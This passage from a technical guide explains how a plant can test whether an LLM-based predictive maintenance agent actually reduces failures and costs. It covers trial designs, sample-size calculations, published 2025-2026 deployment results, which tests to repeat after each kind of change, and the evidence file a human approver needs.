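| Matched machines | Each machine with advice has a partner of similar type, age, load and condition | Staff may have chosen one of the pair for a reason that nobody recorded |
| Staggered introduction | Areas of the plant start using the agent in random order, some months apart | Staff may use what they have learned in areas that are still waiting |
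| Random assignment | Chance decides which eligible machines or alerts get the advice | The result may not apply to the high-consequence machines left out |

Inspection findings are available first and are inexpensive to collect, so every trial should include them. They normally come only from machines that somebody chose to open, so the crew should also use planned outages to inspect some machines that the agent judged normal, and apply the same wear limits to both groups.

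Matching is the weakest of the other three because, like the estimates from past repairs, it cannot correct for anything the records leave out. Vanderschueren and colleagues' method adjusts for recorded differences more thoroughly than simple matching does, but it has the same limit. They describe random assignment as ideal but often too expensive or impractical.

Introducing the agent in stages is probably the best choice for a company with many similar units, since every unit eventually gets it. If failures decrease across all units in the same month, including those that don't have the agent yet, the cause is something other than the agent, such as cooler weather.

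Random assignment is acceptable only when the agent's advice and the present routine are both safe. This could include an alert on a pump with a standby, but not one on a turbine bearing at 118 °C.

A plant could borrow its trial design from medicine. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes how Penda, a healthcare provider, randomly gave half of the clinicians in each clinic access to an AI adviser. For the other half, the adviser ran in shadow mode, recording the warnings it would have shown. Penda made its final improvements in an induction period and reviewed adverse events throughout. A plant could randomly choose half of its pumps to receive the agent's advice and run the agent in shadow mode on the rest. Assigning pumps is easier than assigning analysts, but an analyst who works with the agent on some pumps may start to treat the others differently.

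### How many machines a trial needs

Suppose 10% of a company's pumps fail each year, and managers hope the agent will cut this to 8%. The number of machines needed in each group is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which limits the risk of reporting an effect that does not exist. The 0.84 gives 80% power, or an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The result is 7.84 × 0.1636 / 0.0004, or about 3,200 machines per group for one year.

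Few plants have 6,400 comparable pumps. With 200 pumps in each group, a trial could reliably detect only a fall in the failure rate from 10% to about 3%. If it found no significant difference, the agent might still be preventing a fifth of the failures or causing additional ones.

Measures that change more often need fewer cases:

| Change to detect | Needed in each group |
|---|---|
| Yearly failures fall from 10% to 8% | 3,200 machines |
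| Yearly failures fall from 10% to 5% | 430 machines |
| Inspections that find nothing wrong fall from 60% to 50% | 385 inspections |

A medium-sized plant could manage the last of these within a year or two, provided that it counts missed faults as well.

Penda's use of shadow mode for the comparison group suggests another way to shrink the trial, which is to compare only the pumps for which the agent and the present routine recommend different things. Where they agree, the advice cannot change the outcome. Suppose they differ for 20% of pumps, and the advice cuts yearly failures among those pumps from 30% to 20%. If 5% of the other pumps fail each year, the overall failure rate still falls from 10% to 8%. The trial then needs about 290 pumps per group for which the recommendations differ, and a group of 1,450 should contain that many. This more than halves the trial, but only if the software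 records the disagreements in both groups before anyone knows the outcomes.

Assigning whole areas or crews further increases the number of pumps needed, because pumps that share a crew tend to do well or badly together. With 40 pumps per crew and a within-crew correlation of only 0.02, the number rises from 3,200 to about 5,700.

The trial should also add up the total cost, because preventing failures can cost more than it saves. Vanderschueren and colleagues use this formula for each running period:

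cost = (cost per planned visit × visits) + (cost per overhaul × overhauls) + (cost per failure × failures)

In their rescaled data, a planned visit costs 73 euros on average, a failure 104 and an overhaul 207. An agent that added two visits to prevent one failure would lose 42 euros, while one that added two visits to prevent one overhaul would save 61. These are the costs to a maintenance contractor. A plant would also have to count its lost production, which could easily turn the 42-euro loss into a saving. It would then have to include the cost of the software and of the time its staff spend on reviews.

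### What deployments in 2025 and 2026 report

The available results are mostly about time, and no published trial from these two years appears to have measured whether a language-model agent reduces machine failures, downtime or total maintenance cost.

*AI-Assisted Knowledge Access for Legacy Enterprise Asset Management in Energy Operations* (Mercier, de Costa and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest measurements, from a pilot at Ontario Power Generation, a Canadian electricity company. The pilot tested an assistant that answers questions about the company's work-management software, its data and its procedures. With nine participants, the median task time fell from 14.2 minutes to 8.3. The share of tasks finished without an expert's help rose from 58% to 76%, but with so few people this could easily be chance (p = 0.317).

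Saving six minutes per lookup is useful, and the researchers acknowledge that their sample is small. However, the assistant helps people find a screen or a procedure and does not decide what to do with a machine. The pilot is therefore weak evidence about maintenance recommendations, even within the same company. O'Donncha and colleagues report a much larger saving in review time for the Condition Insight Agent, but no failure data support that result either.

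A refinery trial is closer to the decisions operators make. Control Global's *Honeywell AI pilot aids coker unit operations at TotalEnergies refinery* describes AI guidance for alarms on more than 300 measuring points in a coker, a unit that processes heavy oil residue. Site experts approved the guidance before operators received it, and the system is now in an extended evaluation. A company representative said it was highly valuable for newer operators. The order of the steps is sound, but the representative's judgement is an impression, with no figures showing better responses or fewer upsets.

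Claims of larger effects come mainly from companies with something to sell:

- 24x7's *AI Enabling 39% Faster Repairs, Field Service Report Shows* relays a figure from a 2025 report by Aquant, which supplies such tools. The data cover nearly 160 service organisations and more than 600,000 service records. A sample of that size makes chance an unlikely explanation, but organisations that buy AI tools may also have better technicians or easier repairs.
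- Waites' *A Reliability Outlook to 2030 The Execution Era of Predictive Maintenance* puts the saving from one early catch at $11 million. The company's monitoring system found a cracked shaft in a 40-year-old mill in Belgium, and a replacement bearing would have taken months to arrive. The crack was real, but the $11 million depends on a breakdown that did not happen. The catch also came from vibration monitoring, which does not need a language model.
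- Emerson's *Ovation AI Predictive Maintenance Agent* advertises less troubleshooting time from a product that only gives advice. Its plan to keep a labelled history of advice and outcomes could be more valuable, because customers could use that history to check the claim.

The review *Toward Autonomous LLM-Based AI Agents for Predictive Maintenance* cites a 20% rise in operational productivity after an oil and gas company adopted language models. Productivity can rise because engineers find documents faster, so the figure does not show that equipment fails less often.

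Measuring the results of predictive maintenance was a problem long before language models. *Military Readiness* (2022), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the armed services "generally lack metrics" for this, two decades after the Defense Department's first policy on predictive maintenance. The Navy has since adopted measures such as unscheduled maintenance hours per flight hour and mean time between failures. As of January 2026, GAO listed its recommendations on metrics for the Army, Marine Corps and Air Force as open. A plant can adapt the Navy's measures by counting failures and hours of unplanned maintenance per 1,000 running hours. It should start at least a year before introducing the agent, because it cannot properly reconstruct a baseline afterwards.

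### Which changes require which tests

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) points out that suppliers release new models, organisations adjust prompts and document collections change, so testing has to continue after release. Repeating every test after every small edit would be impractical. A plant could match the tests to the change:

| Change | Tests to repeat | Where the agent resumes |
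|---|---|---|
| Language model | All tests of the agent, including inverted alarms, private past cases and the comparison with the specialist model | Shadow running |
| Prompt | Private past cases, pass rate at the gates and share of alarms escalated | Same stage if the recommended actions stay the same, otherwise shadow running |
| Tool or specialist model | The tool alone on unfamiliar machines, then all cases that use it | Shadow running for those cases |
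| Manual or procedure | A fixed set of questions, and a check that the agent cites the new version | Same stage after passing |
| Modified machine | Gate rules, isolation procedure, digital twin and past cases that the change affects | Shadow running for that machine |
| New class of machine or more authority | The hazard analysis, then all tests for the new use | Shadow running |

Ontario Power Generation's pilot shows that the routine for documents is workable. Its team loads updated documents into a separate copy of the system, runs a fixed set of questions, and releases the update only if the answers pass. Mercier and colleagues report that this reduced the errors caused by document updates.

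Staff should look at individual cases as well as the total number passed. Suppose the old version passes 190 of 200 cases and the new one passes 191. The new version may have fixed seven cases and broken six, and one of the six might be the case about isolating the turning gear. If a safety-related case passed before and now fails, staff should block the release even if the total has improved.

A change of model also restarts the count of clean cases. If the supplier replaces the model every month and the plant collects 100 cases a month, no version will reach 300. The contract should therefore fix the model version for the length of the trial and require notice of any change. To catch unannounced changes, software can send the agent the same 20 test alarms every night and alert the trial engineer if the recommended actions vary more than usual.

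### The file that supports approval

The person who approves wider use needs enough evidence to refuse it. The file should contain:

- the exact model, prompt, tools, documents, machines, site and level of authority that the approval covers
- the hazard analysis, with a list of the safeguards it assumes and the person who maintains each one
- the results on past cases, with the worst failures in full and the scores of the specialist model and the existing staff on the same cases
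- the gate rules, their sources, and the altered records that engineers used to test them
- the simulator's range of validity, if the agent relies on one
- the trial plan, dated before the trial began, with every later change to it
- the number of independent cases, harmful recommendations and upper bound for each kind of action
- every stop and return to an earlier stage, with the cause and the correction
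- the measured effect on failures, downtime and cost, with its margin of error, or a plain statement that nobody has measured it
- the table of changes and tests, and the name of the person who decides which row applies.

The supplier can contribute test results, but a plant engineer who can explain them should sign for them. The approval should expire after a set period, perhaps a year, and the agent goes back to shadow running if nobody has renewed it by then.
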